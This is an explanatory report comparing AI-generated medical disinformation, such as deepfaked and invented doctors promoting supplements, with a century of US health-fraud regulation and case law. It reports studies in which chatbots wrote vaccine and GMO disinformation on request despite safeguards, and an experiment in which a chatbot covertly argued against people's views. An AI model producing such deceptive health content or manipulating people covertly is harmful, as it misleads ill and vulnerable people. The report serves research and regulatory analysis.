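# Lessons from Regulating Fraudulent Health Claims for AI-Generated Medical Disinformation

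## What is AI-generated medical disinformation, and why compare it with health fraud?

AI-generated medical disinformation is false health content that people make with generative AI to mislead others. It includes articles, social media posts, images, cloned voices and, most visibly, videos in which a doctor recommends a remedy or warns against a vaccine. The doctor may be invented or may be a real person whose face and voice were copied.

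Health fraud, the older problem, is the sale of a product or service using health claims that are false or lack adequate evidence. Governments have fought it for more than a century, since the days of patent medicines. They have required proof, banned whole classes of advertisement, ordered warnings, and taken action against the advertising agencies and other businesses that sellers depend on. Industries have also written their own codes. The results were mixed, but this is the fullest record of what happens when a society tries to stop false health claims made on a large scale.

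### Terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing material. Large language models (LLMs) produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a 2026 paper on health communication, describes how these tools can be combined, with an LLM writing the script and a video model generating the clinician who speaks it.

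A deepfake is a generated or manipulated image, recording or video that passes for something real. The European Union's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, adds that the content must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". That wording fits a copied professor more easily than an invented doctor, who resembles no existing person. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body of US physicians, leaves a similar gap. Its *AI generated deepfakes* calls for a ban on misleading AI uses of a physician's identity, but an invented doctor has no identity to misuse. The term "synthetic doctor" covers any AI-generated figure that poses as a clinician, whether copied or invented.

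A health claim is a statement that a product, practice or substance prevents, treats, cures or causes a condition, or improves health. "Sunscreen causes cancer" is a health claim, although it advertises nothing. Legal definitions are often narrower. The EU's 2006 regulation on food claims limits the term to claims that link a food, or something in it, to health. US labelling law sorts claims into classes with different rules, and a single word can change the class. For example, Lath writes in *False and Deceptive Health Claims* that a supplement promising relief from "occasional heartburn" may face looser rules than one for "heartburn".

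Disinformation is falsehood that people create or spread on purpose to mislead, whereas misinformation is spread inadvertently, according to Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*. When an LLM writes the text, they attribute the intent to the person exploiting the model. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study by the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, reports that academics mostly use "disinformation" more narrowly, for knowing falsehoods with a political or social aim, and class falsehoods told for money as scams, hoaxes and clickbait. The broader definition works better for health because the same video can serve a political or social aim and also make money.

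US regulators can treat a health claim as fraudulent or deceptive even if the seller did not intend to deceive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines health fraud as the deceptive promotion or sale of products that science has not proven safe and effective for the advertised use. This definition, from the FDA's *CPG Sec 120.500 Health Fraud* (1995), covers both sellers who deceive deliberately and those who do not understand what they are selling. Under its *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, similarly judges an advertisement by what reasonable consumers understand from it, whatever the marketer meant.

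So health fraud and disinformation only partly overlap. A herbalist who sells a worthless tea as a cancer cure commits health fraud, but isn't spreading disinformation if he sincerely believes in the tea. An activist who fabricates a vaccine scandal is spreading disinformation, which isn't health fraud if she has nothing to sell. Someone who poses as an invented doctor and links to a supplement shop is doing both.

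When a chatbot gives an honest user the wrong dose, the error is not disinformation, because nobody means to mislead the user. Such errors can still do serious damage, and *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) warns that even well-meant generated advice can spread small inaccuracies and outdated guidance faster than anyone can review them. The remedies are mostly testing and product safety measures. But if a supplement company copies the chatbot's mistake into an advertisement, the claim becomes the company's own, and the company has to be able to support it.

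### Three kinds of generated falsehood

Some AI-generated content is used to sell products. In August 2025, a colleague asked David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor and professor at the University of Liverpool, whether he knew he was on TikTok. Someone had altered footage of him speaking at a conference so that he appeared to describe a supposed menopause symptom called "thermometer leg" and recommend a probiotic from a company named Wellness Nest, though he is not a menopause expert. The Full Fact investigation *how academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) found that the same account had made similar fakes of other academics and health officials.

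Other content earns money from attention. YouTube shares advertising revenue with people whose videos draw viewers, so a false health video can earn money for its maker without selling a product. *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026) reports that the platform generally allows AI-generated video but refuses to pay some of the people who make it. In South Korea, for example, after a legislator complained about fake doctors in videos on health in old age, Google reviewed 100 videos, stopped ten of them from earning money and closed ten channels, according to *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* ("Grandma, do you watch health videos on YouTube?") (Kim Dong-hyun, 2026).

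Other content spreads a belief for ideological or political ends. In November 2025 Modi and colleagues asked six chatbot platforms to write up false claims, including that genetically modified foods are a tool of population control. Four of the six produced disinformation for at least some of the prompts. An article making that claim doesn't sell readers anything, and whoever requests it may only want to make them distrustful.

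These motives mix in practice. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by a Spanish fact-checking organisation, describes Facebook accounts that pose as doctors and tell followers that mRNA vaccines cause "turbo cancers", a condition medicine does not recognise. The accounts exist to send people to websites that sell supplements, guides and books. *Attacks by Content* (2025), a paper on automated fact-checking, explains that falsehoods about vaccines can help sales by making people more receptive to an alternative cure offered later. A regulator who examines a single post may see only a political opinion, and has to follow the account's links to find the business.

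### From developer to audience

Several parties stand between a false claim and any harm, and the Taylor-Robinson videos involve most of them.

The model developer trains the AI system, lets others use it, and builds in safeguards, which are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. The AI Act calls the developer a "provider". The author is the person who chooses the face, writes or generates the script and posts the result. The AI Act calls a person or body that uses an AI system a "deployer", but the European Commission text excludes personal, non-professional use. The term therefore probably covers someone who makes fake doctors to earn commission, but not someone who makes them at home out of conviction. Full Fact traced the Liverpool videos to an account called @better_healthy_life, but named no person behind it.

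A seller may also be involved. Wellness Nest uses affiliate marketing, paying people to send buyers to its website, and the account's profile linked to that site. The company told Full Fact that the accounts posting deepfakes were "100% unaffiliated" with it, and pointed to an earlier statement that its terms forbid exaggerated claims and that a small team cannot monitor affiliates around the world. Full Fact could not establish whether the links earned anyone a commission, but it found a blog that taught readers how to make money from Wellness Nest with deepfake videos and linked to guides on evading the platforms' detection. A seller can thus profit from a claim without being closely tied to whoever made it, which is a recurring difficulty in health fraud law.

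The advertising platform carries the claim to its audience, either as a paid advertisement or, as in this case, as an ordinary post that its algorithm recommends. TikTok first told the university that it had found no violation. It later restricted the videos' visibility, but banned the account only after Full Fact wrote to it in September, by which time the "thermometer leg" video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderation error.

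When a viewer buys something, the payment always goes through a bank or card processor, which rarely sees the claim that led to the sale. When content earns money from attention alone, the platform makes the payment.

A false health claim causes harm only if people believe it and act on it. The FDA distinguishes direct health hazards, where the product itself injures someone, from indirect ones, where a patient who relies on the product delays or abandons proper treatment. Disinformation that sells nothing can also cause indirect harm, for instance when it leads someone to refuse a vaccine, but often it causes no harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 pieces of false content, on all subjects, that were known or suspected to involve AI. They judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the content.

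Each of the older regimes targets one of these links. Substantiation rules apply to the seller and require advertisers to hold evidence before making a claim. Pre-authorisation also applies to the seller, and makes a claim unlawful until an authority has approved it. Other rules apply to intermediaries, which are the publishers, advertising agencies, platforms, banks and domain registrars between the maker of a claim and its audience or buyers. Disclosures, such as the disclaimer on a supplement bottle, are meant for the audience. Self-regulation binds the industry that writes the rules, and an AI developer's safeguards are a recent form of it. These regimes apply least to an author who has nothing to sell.

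### Who regulates what

In the United States, the FTC and the FDA divide most of the work of regulating health claims. Under a 1971 agreement, the FTC has primary responsibility for advertising and the FDA for labelling, which includes packaging, product inserts and promotional material at the point of sale. The FDA also handles advertising for prescription drugs, as the King & Spalding law firm note *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore* points out. The two categories overlap online, where a website that sells a supplement counts as both.

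A TikTok doctor who links to a supplement shop would normally fall under the FTC's authority. The FTC counts social media posts, influencer marketing and press interviews as advertising when marketers use them to raise demand for a product. It acts after health advertisements appear rather than approving them in advance. Between 1998 and December 2022, it settled or adjudicated more than 200 cases over health-related products.

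In the United Kingdom, the industry-funded Advertising Standards Authority deals with most misleading advertisements, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medicines and their promotion. In the EU, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the science behind health claims for foods, and the European Commission decides whether to permit them. National authorities enforce these rules and also regulate the advertising of medicines.

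All of these bodies regulate products or advertisements. The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", which is hard to apply to a fabricated vaccine story with nothing for sale. The US Constitution also protects such a story more strongly than it protects advertising.

### The comparison

Health fraud resembles AI-generated medical disinformation in that sellers produced it in bulk, aimed much of it at people who were ill or frightened, and borrowed the authority of medicine. One FTC example is a weight-loss brochure with pictures of doctors in white coats looking through microscopes. The agency says such pictures probably imply clinical proof even if the text never mentions any. A synthetic doctor implies the same, and can also be given a name.

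Traditional health fraud helped regulators in two ways. Each claim cost money to make and distribute, whether for printing, newspaper space, air time or an actor, and it usually led to a seller. Lath recounts the case of ZyCal Bioceuticals, which marketed pills as a way to grow bone and cartilage. The FTC could name the company, quote its promotional material and report its sales. From 2014 to 2017, health professionals bought over $3.1 million worth of the product and consumers over $1.5 million worth, after returns. In 2023 the FTC barred the company from repeating the claims without evidence.

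Misleading health videos were already getting cheaper to make before AI could generate a doctor to present them. McGill University's *The “Don’t Trust Your Doctor” Facebook Videos That Lie to You* critiques an hour-long pitch for a gut supplement and notes that one person at a computer can assemble such a film from stock footage. The voice in the video also sounded artificial. But the video was still selling a product, and the university's science communication office could confirm which doctor was behind it. Generative AI removes most of the remaining production cost, and content driven by belief rather than profit has no seller.

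Anti-fraud law can still apply to health misinformation when money changes hands, although some would say that fraud is the wrong model. In *When Power Meets the Wellness Algorithm*, Kent argues that health misinformation now comes from presidents, celebrity doctors and familiar influencers rather than shifty snake oil salesmen. Anti-fraud law was certainly not designed for presidential speeches, but Kent also lists the affiliate links, supplements and wellness courses that turn this kind of attention into income.

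We need to test how far each mechanism depended on claims being expensive to make and sellers being identifiable. A duty to hold evidence has little effect on an author nobody can find, and case-by-case enforcement works only if an agency can handle the number of cases. Email spam for drugs is the closest historical test case because a million messages cost almost nothing to send, although spammers still needed customers whose card payments would go through.

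## What can generative AI produce, and what has been found in circulation?

In 2023, a team of health professionals and researchers tested how quickly a publicly available language model could write health disinformation. *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* (Menz et al., 2024) reports that the team generated 102 blog articles about vaccines and vaping within 65 minutes. The articles were about 170 words each. Some addressed young parents, and others addressed pregnant people, older people or people with chronic illnesses. The team also had the model add invented testimonials from patients and clinicians, and references that looked scientific. They used other AI tools to make 20 realistic images in less than two minutes. Nobody on the team had special knowledge of how to get past a model's safeguards.

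Text like this costs almost nothing to generate. Developers charge business users by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, the 102 articles come to about 22,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the batch costs 22 cents, or about a fifth of a cent per article. Even at ten times that price, an article costs about two cents. The author's hour of work is worth far more than the text.

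Video costs more, but still very little by the standards of advertising. Harry (2026), in *AI假醫師攻占社群平台 推銷保健品誤導消費者* ("AI fake doctors overrun social platforms"), published in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, gives some figures from a July 2026 New York Times investigation of AI-generated supplement advertisements. A marketing company in China with 40 employees said it could make about 1,200 AI videos a day at roughly $10 each. That is 30 videos a day for each employee, without a clinic, actor or camera crew. Some of the videos advertise toys and electronics rather than supplements.

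Beginners can also use generative AI to advertise health products. The Guardian journalist Rebecca Seal built an online supplement shop, which she never opened, and 12 virtual characters to advertise it in one working day, with no specialist skills and for less than £100, according to SecurityLab's *У вашего доктора может не быть ни диплома, ни тела* (2026) ("Your doctor may have neither a diploma nor a body").

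### What investigators have found

Most of what we know about real use comes from journalists and fact-checkers, who usually search for the content and then follow the platform's recommendations. For *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026), Science Feedback searched TikTok for "doctor advice", opened the accounts that came up, and used the Suggested Accounts feature to find similar ones. Within a few hours it had found 18 English-language accounts posting videos of AI-generated doctors. Most had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos from one account had drawn more than 14 million views.

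Most of the 18 accounts did not openly sell anything. Science Feedback suspects their owners were building an audience so that they could make money later, by selling the accounts or collecting TikTok's payments to creators. To join the payment scheme, an account needs at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and its videos must last more than a minute. Several of the accounts had many times the required followers, and all the videos the fact-checkers analysed were long enough.

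Facebook has much larger networks. The 232 English and Spanish profiles and pages that Maldita.es identified in September 2026 had 81.5 million followers in total, counting people once for each account they follow. Only 37 of the accounts posed as doctors, while others posed as grandparents or healers. But 84 accounts (36.2%) published videos with AI-generated doctors, so more than half of those 84 presented the doctor as a guest instead of posing as one.

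Of the 37 doctor accounts, 29 were in Spanish. All 29 published misinformation about illnesses, and 41% made unsupported claims about cancer. In one video, a "Dr Alejandro Gómez" says that four fruits starve cancer cells and invites viewers to comment "NATURAL" to receive an e-book. It had more than 19,000 views, and one viewer thanked the doctor for his advice.

In January 2026, Indicator, an outlet that investigates digital deception, found dozens of accounts with synthetic doctors, mostly on Instagram, Facebook and Threads. Some sold health products and e-books. As Science Feedback notes, Indicator also warned that the people behind such accounts copy each other's scripts and even whole videos. The number of accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many people run them.

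The New York Times instead analysed hundreds of advertisements. Many appeared to target older women, according to the newspaper's summary in beSpacific's *The Fake Influencers Selling Wellness on Your Feed*. The invented doctors and healers stood in clinics with fake diplomas behind them. EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* reports that some told viewers a supplement worked better than prescription medicine. The advertisers also used American flags and suburban houses to make the scenes look familiar. Harry adds that several of the advertisements kept running until the newspaper asked the platforms about them.

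In 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, a seller named Chang explains why he targets older people. He says "elderly health" is extremely profitable because Americans have no free healthcare and buy many health products. He usually generates influencers who look old, because he considers them relatable and credible.

Some of this advertising is careless. In *Fake AI doctors used to promote one-star antifungal treatment* (October 2026), Summers examined a Facebook page that was running more than 200 advertisements. Dozens of them showed AI-generated medical professionals recommending a pen for toenail fungus. One of these professionals appeared in front of a diagram of a foot with four toes, titled "ANOTOLMARY FOOT". The seller claimed on its website to have more than 50,000 satisfied customers on the review site Trustpilot, where it had two reviews,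 both with one star. Summers could not find the pen on Australia's register of therapeutic goods.

*The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* (Silverman, 2026) describes the largest case, in which more than 70 fake doctors and health experts promoted diet apps, supplements and devices on Meta's platforms. Indicator and six other newsrooms analysed more than 30,000 advertisements, obtained company records and interviewed former employees. They traced the operation to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian group of companies with revenue of €404.3 million in 2025. Meta showed the sampled advertisements 443 million times in the EU, according to Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse*.

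More than 3,000 of the advertisements quoted an endocrinologist called Elizabeth Hartman, who appeared with at least 40 different faces. Many of her photographs were AI-generated, stock images or impossible to verify. A company can also invent a doctor with a stock photograph and a name, so the case is only partly about AI. SecurityLab reports that Kilo suspended sales of five apps in November, after journalists sent questions and the company began an internal audit. Lithuania's consumer protection authority has since said that the case may show signs of fraud, according to 15min's *Vartotojų apsaugos tarnyba apie „Kilo“*.

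We can't tell from these investigations what share of online health content features a synthetic doctor. The investigators went looking for fakes, so their counts are minimums. The counts also use different units. SecurityLab cites 1,046 YouTube channels with virtual doctors and about 1.84 billion views, but a view doesn't mean that someone watched to the end or believed the doctor.

### The David Taylor-Robinson case

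Taylor-Robinson, the doctor shown in the videos, is a real person and objected to them. A colleague alerted him to the videos on 11 August 2025. The conference was a Public Health England event where he had spoken about the north-south health divide. Some of the videos used footage of his appearance before a parliamentary select committee in May 2025.

In the "thermometer leg" video, the altered version of the professor claims that women who overheat at night during menopause stick one leg out from under the blanket. He praises the probiotic's "ten science-backed plant extracts", says that women he works with often report deeper sleep and fewer hot flushes within weeks, and asks husbands to share the video. Full Fact did not check the health claims, but the endorsement and the clinical experience behind it were certainly false.

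After TikTok rejected the university's complaint, Taylor-Robinson and his children reported the videos. A couple of days later TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules, but it only restricted them. The Health Foundation, a charity that funds some of Full Fact's work, then alerted the fact-checkers, and TikTok banned the account in response to their email of 24 September. The ban came at least 44 days after the videos were discovered, even though the victim was a professor with the support of a university press office and TikTok had already accepted his complaint.

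By then the "thermometer leg" video had 7,691 likes, 459 comments and 2,878 bookmarks. One viewer wrote, "OMG that's so me," and another thought the products sounded good but expensive. Taylor-Robinson told Full Fact that a friend's wife had almost believed the video until her daughter pointed out that it was fake.

The same account had posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of Public Health England, apparently based on a talk at the same conference. Selbie called the one he saw "an amazing imitation", although its content was nonsense. The account had also posted a much cruder video that seemed to show the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich discussing menopause in a mixture of American and British accents.

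### Borrowed and invented authority

People have several ways to put a doctor's authority behind a claim. They can alter real footage, as in Taylor-Robinson's case, or generate a doctor's voice and likeness. Some of the accounts that Science Feedback found imitated Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, two orthopaedic surgeons who host the podcast "Talking With Docs". One of the fakes wore a cap with the podcast's logo. Some people use only a real doctor's name, as French-language YouTube channels have done, and others invent a doctor.

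In their review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who copies a real clinician takes over authority the clinician has already earned, while someone who invents one has to create the appearance of expertise from nothing. A white coat, a consulting room and a title supply much of that appearance.

The promoters of one shop seem to have moved from impersonating real people to inventing experts. *Fake Doctors on Social Media*, by the Polish fact-checking organisation Pravda Association, describes at least 30 profiles in countries including Poland, Italy, Germany, France, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom. All of them promoted shilajit, a resinous supplement, and sent buyers to Wellness Nest, the shop in the Taylor-Robinson videos. Earlier deepfakes for its products had used well-known doctors and celebrities.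 The newer profiles featured unknown "experts", and the same faces often appeared under different names and nationalities. The investigators think affiliate commissions probably fund this promotion, which the company denies.

Pravda Association doesn't explain the change, but one advantage of an invented doctor is that no colleague will recognise him and send an email. Taylor-Robinson could complain of impersonation, which TikTok had a rule against. With an invented doctor, someone has to show that the doctor is fake or that the claim is false, and no particular person has a reason to do so.

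AI-generated text can also make a weak claim look established. Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, calls this "clinical language shielding". Fluent medical terms and fabricated citations make the claim seem credible, so readers may accept it without examining it. A model can invent a reference in seconds, but checking it means searching for the paper and, if a real one turns up, working out whether it supports the claim, which few people scrolling through social media will do.

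Limited experimental evidence suggests that generated text can be convincing. In a study of 697 people by Spitale and colleagues, summarised by Baydili and colleagues, participants mistook false tweets for true ones more often when the language model GPT-3 had written them than when a person had. They also struggled to tell which tweets came from the model. GPT-3 is now a very old model, and the study used short messages without a doctor's face. Malkoç cites research in which listeners correctly identified AI voice clones only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between real and fake.

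A single author can also create the impression that many sources agree. Malkoç uses the term "synthetic chorus effect" for the rapid production of websites, testimonials, profiles and videos that all seem to confirm one claim independently. For example, one weight-loss advertisement in the Kilo investigation had the headline "Cardiologist Warns" but cited a gynaecologist, Dr Miranda Harris. It led to an article, bylined to another physician, that quoted an endocrinologist and a neurologist. They all recommended the same diet app. Silverman reports that none of them was real, so a reader who clicked through to check the advertisement would have found only more invented doctors.

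Malkoç's framework as a whole is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested its central idea that these techniques reinforce each other. Whether or not they do, each new name, face or wording gives a regulator another item to find and assess, even if the claim is the same.

### Does more supply mean more deception?

Some researchers doubt that making false content cheaper to produce changes much. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people could already find far more false content than they would ever read, and that most people read very little of it. Because attention was already scarce, adding more false content would make little difference.

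Health content offers good support for this view. *Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad* (Dupré, 2026) describes an Australian study of 1,000 randomly sampled Instagram and TikTok posts by 100 influencers, dated from March 2024 to March 2025. The researchers found nutrition misinformation in 785 of the posts. Only about a quarter of the influencers had a meaningful background in nutrition.

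Kilo's accounts support the same conclusion. The company spent €221.5 million on marketing in 2025, about 55% of its revenue. Indicator estimates that the advertisements in its sample cost $4.5 million to $7.5 million to run, or roughly $150 to $250 each. That is 15 to 25 times what the Chinese marketing company says it spends on making a video. Production was already a minor cost for a business that buys its audience, and a stock photograph could serve much the same purpose as a generated face.

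But some accounts reach a large audience without paying for it. The TikTok accounts with synthetic doctors drew millions of views for ordinary posts, and a platform's algorithm can show even a new account's video to many people. It's hard to predict which videos will spread. No other video from the account that copied Taylor-Robinson had as large an audience as "thermometer leg". When each attempt costs a few dollars, someone can make hundreds and rely on the few that spread. Producing many cheap videos then becomes a way to win attention, even if the total amount of attention stays the same.

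Simon and colleagues wrote before the most striking experiments on AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot quietly argue against people's opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject arose. After eight weeks, opinion among the 3,160 participants had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade.

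Neither experiment concerned health fraud, and a conversation with a chatbot is very different from a one-minute video. But they suggest that AI can be highly persuasive when it has someone's full attention, and may have little effect when it is only in the background. This fits the view that attention is the main constraint. It also suggests that a synthetic doctor that can answer a patient's questions may be more dangerous than one that only delivers a script.

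Average changes in opinion are a poor measure of whether fraud succeeds, because a seller can ignore everyone who isn't convinced. Maldita.es found accounts sending people to a supplement that cost €29.59 on Amazon. If the maker of a $10 video keeps about a third of that price, one sale roughly covers the cost of the video. A campaign to turn the public against a vaccine has to persuade many more people to have a comparable effect. The objection that supply doesn't matter is therefore stronger for ideological disinformation than for disinformation that sells a product.

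### Harm to patients

No one knows how many people synthetic doctors have harmed. Baydili and colleagues found very little evidence connecting AI-generated misinformation, including medical deepfakes, to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. They treat production, spread, belief, behaviour and injury as separate outcomes, because evidence of one doesn't establish the next. The 102 articles that Menz and colleagues generated show only that AI can produce medical disinformation.

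The best evidence on behaviour comes from studies of older kinds of falsehood. A randomised study by Loomba and colleagues, which Baydili and colleagues discuss, showed that exposure to online misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines could reduce people's intention to get vaccinated. People with a lower intention don't necessarily refuse the vaccine, and we can't tell from this study whether a deepfake would have a larger or smaller effect. Malkoç cites survey data in which people who often saw health misinformation on social media had 1.66 times the odds of distrusting healthcare institutions. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust doctors may well seek out accounts that agree with them.

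Individual cases are hard to interpret too. Pamela Wundrow, a 71-year-old with an autoimmune disease, bought a moringa supplement called Rosabella after seeing it promoted on Facebook. After taking it for months, she learned that US authorities had announced an urgent recall because of salmonella contamination. She did not catch salmonella, but Harry reports that her health got worse while she was taking the supplement and that she suspects a connection. Her illness might have worsened anyway. If the supplement was responsible, contamination or an ingredient could have harmed her even if the company had advertised it honestly.

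The Kilo case leaves a similar gap. SecurityLab notes that the sales made through fake doctors and the number of customers harmed are both unknown. Some apps linked to the company asked users about illnesses, allergies and pregnancy, but the supposedly personalised programmes stayed the same when investigators changed the answers, which is an obvious risk for a pregnant user or someone with diabetes.

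Doctors worry most about patients who give up effective treatment. Sean Mackey, a Stanford professor of anaesthesiology and the subject of a deepfake on TikTok, raised this danger with Full Fact. It is plausible, but such cases would be difficult to count because a patient who stops taking a medicine after watching a video may not remember the video or mention it to a doctor. To measure the effect, researchers would need both viewing records, which platforms hold, and medical records, which hospitals and clinics hold.

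## What must a regulator prove to stop a false health claim?

Injuries from false health claims are hard to count, but regulators rarely have to count them before acting. The required proof has changed several times since 1906, and each change affected which sellers regulators could stop. An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. In a short video that links to a shop, an AI-generated doctor says that a berry extract cures diabetes. The shop's bottles do contain berry extract, but nobody has tested it on people with diabetes. The owner says he sincerely believes in it.

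### What the bottle contains, and what the seller believes

The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 made it a crime to ship a "misbranded" drug between states. A drug was misbranded if its label was false or misleading "in any particular", and federal officials took this to include false promises of a cure. In nearly thirty cases, sellers pleaded guilty or did not contest the seizure of their goods.

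The officials lost that power in 1911. A man named Johnson had shipped tablets and tonics as a "Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", and the indictment alleged that he knew they were worthless. In *United States v. Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in his favour anyway. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes read the act as banning false statements about what a product was, possibly including its strength and purity, but not about what it could do. He noted that the act's examples of misbranding, such as selling one drug under another's name, all concerned identity. Congress had also left these decisions to the Bureau of Chemistry, which could analyse a tablet but was not an obvious choice to judge medical effects.

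Three justices dissented. Charles Evans Hughes, writing for them, accepted that doctors differ about many treatments but thought some claims were "downright falsehoods" on any view. One of the guilty pleas he listed was for a cancer cure called Cancerine, and Johnson's treatment included Cancerine tablets.

Under this reading of the law the berry seller wins easily, because his bottles contain berry extract.

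President William Howard Taft asked Congress to fix the law, warning that "there are none so credulous as sufferers from disease", in a message that a federal appeals court later quoted in *Kar-Ru Chemical Co. v. United States* (1920). Congress responded with the Sherley Amendment of 1912, which covered claims of a cure only if they were both false and fraudulent. The government now had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, though in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916) the U.S. Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to establish intent from the surrounding facts, without a confession.

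Leo Banks Barlett of Pittsburgh sold a worthless mixture called Banbar to people with diabetes as an alternative to insulin. The FDA's *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) recounts that the government presented evidence that Banbar did not work and disproved the maker's evidence that it did, but lost because it had not shown an intent to defraud. The official notice, the National Library of Medicine's *Alleged misbranding of Banbar* (1934), records a jury verdict of not guilty.

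For 26 years, a seller could defend himself by showing only that he personally believed in his remedy, a major weakness in the law according to FDA Consumer's *1938--The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1981). The defence did not always work. Between 1917 and 1934 the FDA took action 23 times against Pabst's Okay Specific, a supposed cure for gonorrhoea. But the need for so many actions against one product shows that the law was not working very well.

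A rule that requires proof of intent to deceive is a poor fit for AI-generated claims. The berry seller can say that a chatbot told him about the extract and that he had no reason to doubt it. The synthetic doctor would count against him, because he must know she doesn't exist, and a jury might infer that he was lying about the berries too. But he could reply that he only used her to present a claim he believed.

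The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 removed the need to prove intent. The case of Charles and Peter Kaadt, two Indiana doctors who treated diabetes with a mixture of vinegar and saltpetre, shows the effect. In 1940 a jury acquitted Charles of mail fraud, which requires intent. A jury later convicted both brothers of misbranding under the new act. Specialists testified that medical authorities agreed the mixture was worthless. Patients who had cut down or stopped their insulin suffered comas, permanent eye injuries, and gangrene that led to amputations.

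The Kaadts argued on appeal that they had honestly expressed their opinions and that doctors often disagree. The Seventh Circuit upheld their convictions in *United States v. Kaadt* (1948). It treated the medical consensus as a fact that prosecutors could prove, and held that the earlier acquittal didn't matter because misbranding no longer involved fraud. The berry seller's honest belief would not help him under this act either. The National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding of Kaadt Diabetic Treatment* records that each brother received three consecutive one-year prison terms and a $1,000 fine.

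### Harm to competitors or to consumers

By the 1930s many sellers had learned to keep false claims off their labels. After the FDA acted against Lydia Pinkham's Vegetable Compound in 1915, the company moved its claims to the radio. The makers of Vapo-Cresolene, a coal-tar vapour sold for diphtheria and influenza, moved theirs to advertisements. The FDA had no authority over advertising. The FTC had some authority, but Congress had founded it in 1914 mainly to protect competition.

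Raladam sold Marmola, a weight-loss product containing dried thyroid, as a safe and scientific treatment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that people could not safely use it without medical supervision, and ordered the company to stop. In *FTC v. Raladam* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the advertisements were dangerously misleading but ruled against the order. The law at that time forbade only "unfair methods of competition", and the FTC had not shown that Raladam's advertising took business from anyone. None of the company's supposed rivals had testified. Doctors had warned about the product, but the Court did not count them as competitors because they practised a profession rather than selling remedies.

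Under this rule, the FTC could stop the berry video only if it showed that the video threatened the trade of other businesses selling diabetes remedies. Proof that a patient gave up insulin because of the video would not be enough. The justices doubted that Congress wanted to protect "one knave from the unfair competition of another".

The FTC sued Raladam again in 1935. This time it documented the rival products, and in 1942 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed it to infer that false claims would divert customers from them. Congress had already banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in the Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938, so the FTC no longer had to prove that a seller's deception hurt its competitors.

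The FTC had to show that a claim was false or misleading, which could take a lot of evidence even when the company had little of its own. *Evolution of Health Claim Substantiation* (2020), a history published by the National Association of Attorneys General, describes the case against Koch Laboratories, which advertised three products for conditions including cancer, diabetes, leprosy and malaria. The FTC called 33 doctors and scientists to testify that the products were useless, and the company answered with 29 doctors and 150 case histories. Under cross-examination, the company's witnesses admitted that they had not done biopsies or laboratory tests to confirm that the patients they treated for tumours had cancer, and the FTC won.

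### Making the advertiser produce the evidence

The FTC shifted much of the work of proof to advertisers in a 1972 decision on Pfizer, which had advertised a sunburn treatment called Un-Burn as an anaesthetic for the nerves. The commissioners dismissed the complaint, but they warned that making a claim without a "reasonable basis" broke the law whether or not the claim was true.

According to the FTC's (1984) policy statement on advertising substantiation, consumers assume that a company has some good reason for any objective claim it makes about a product. They would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the company had none. A company without evidence therefore misleads consumers by implying that it has some, even if the product turns out to work.

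The FTC has to show what the advertisement claimed and that the company had inadequate evidence for that claim. It doesn't have to show that the product doesn't work. If a university tested the berry extract next year and found that it cured diabetes, the seller would still have broken the law on the day he posted the video. The FTC would probably leave him alone, because its policy allows it to consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, but he could not use that evidence as a defence.

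A recent settlement illustrates how little the FTC may need to prove. NextMed, a telehealth company, advertised that members of its weight-loss program lost an average of 53 pounds, or 23% of their body weight. According to Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program*, the FTC alleged that the company neither tracked its members' weight nor knew what they weighed at the start. On those facts, the agency does not have to find out how much weight members actually lost. The company and its principals agreed to pay $150,000 in the case, which also covered hidden fees and fake reviews.

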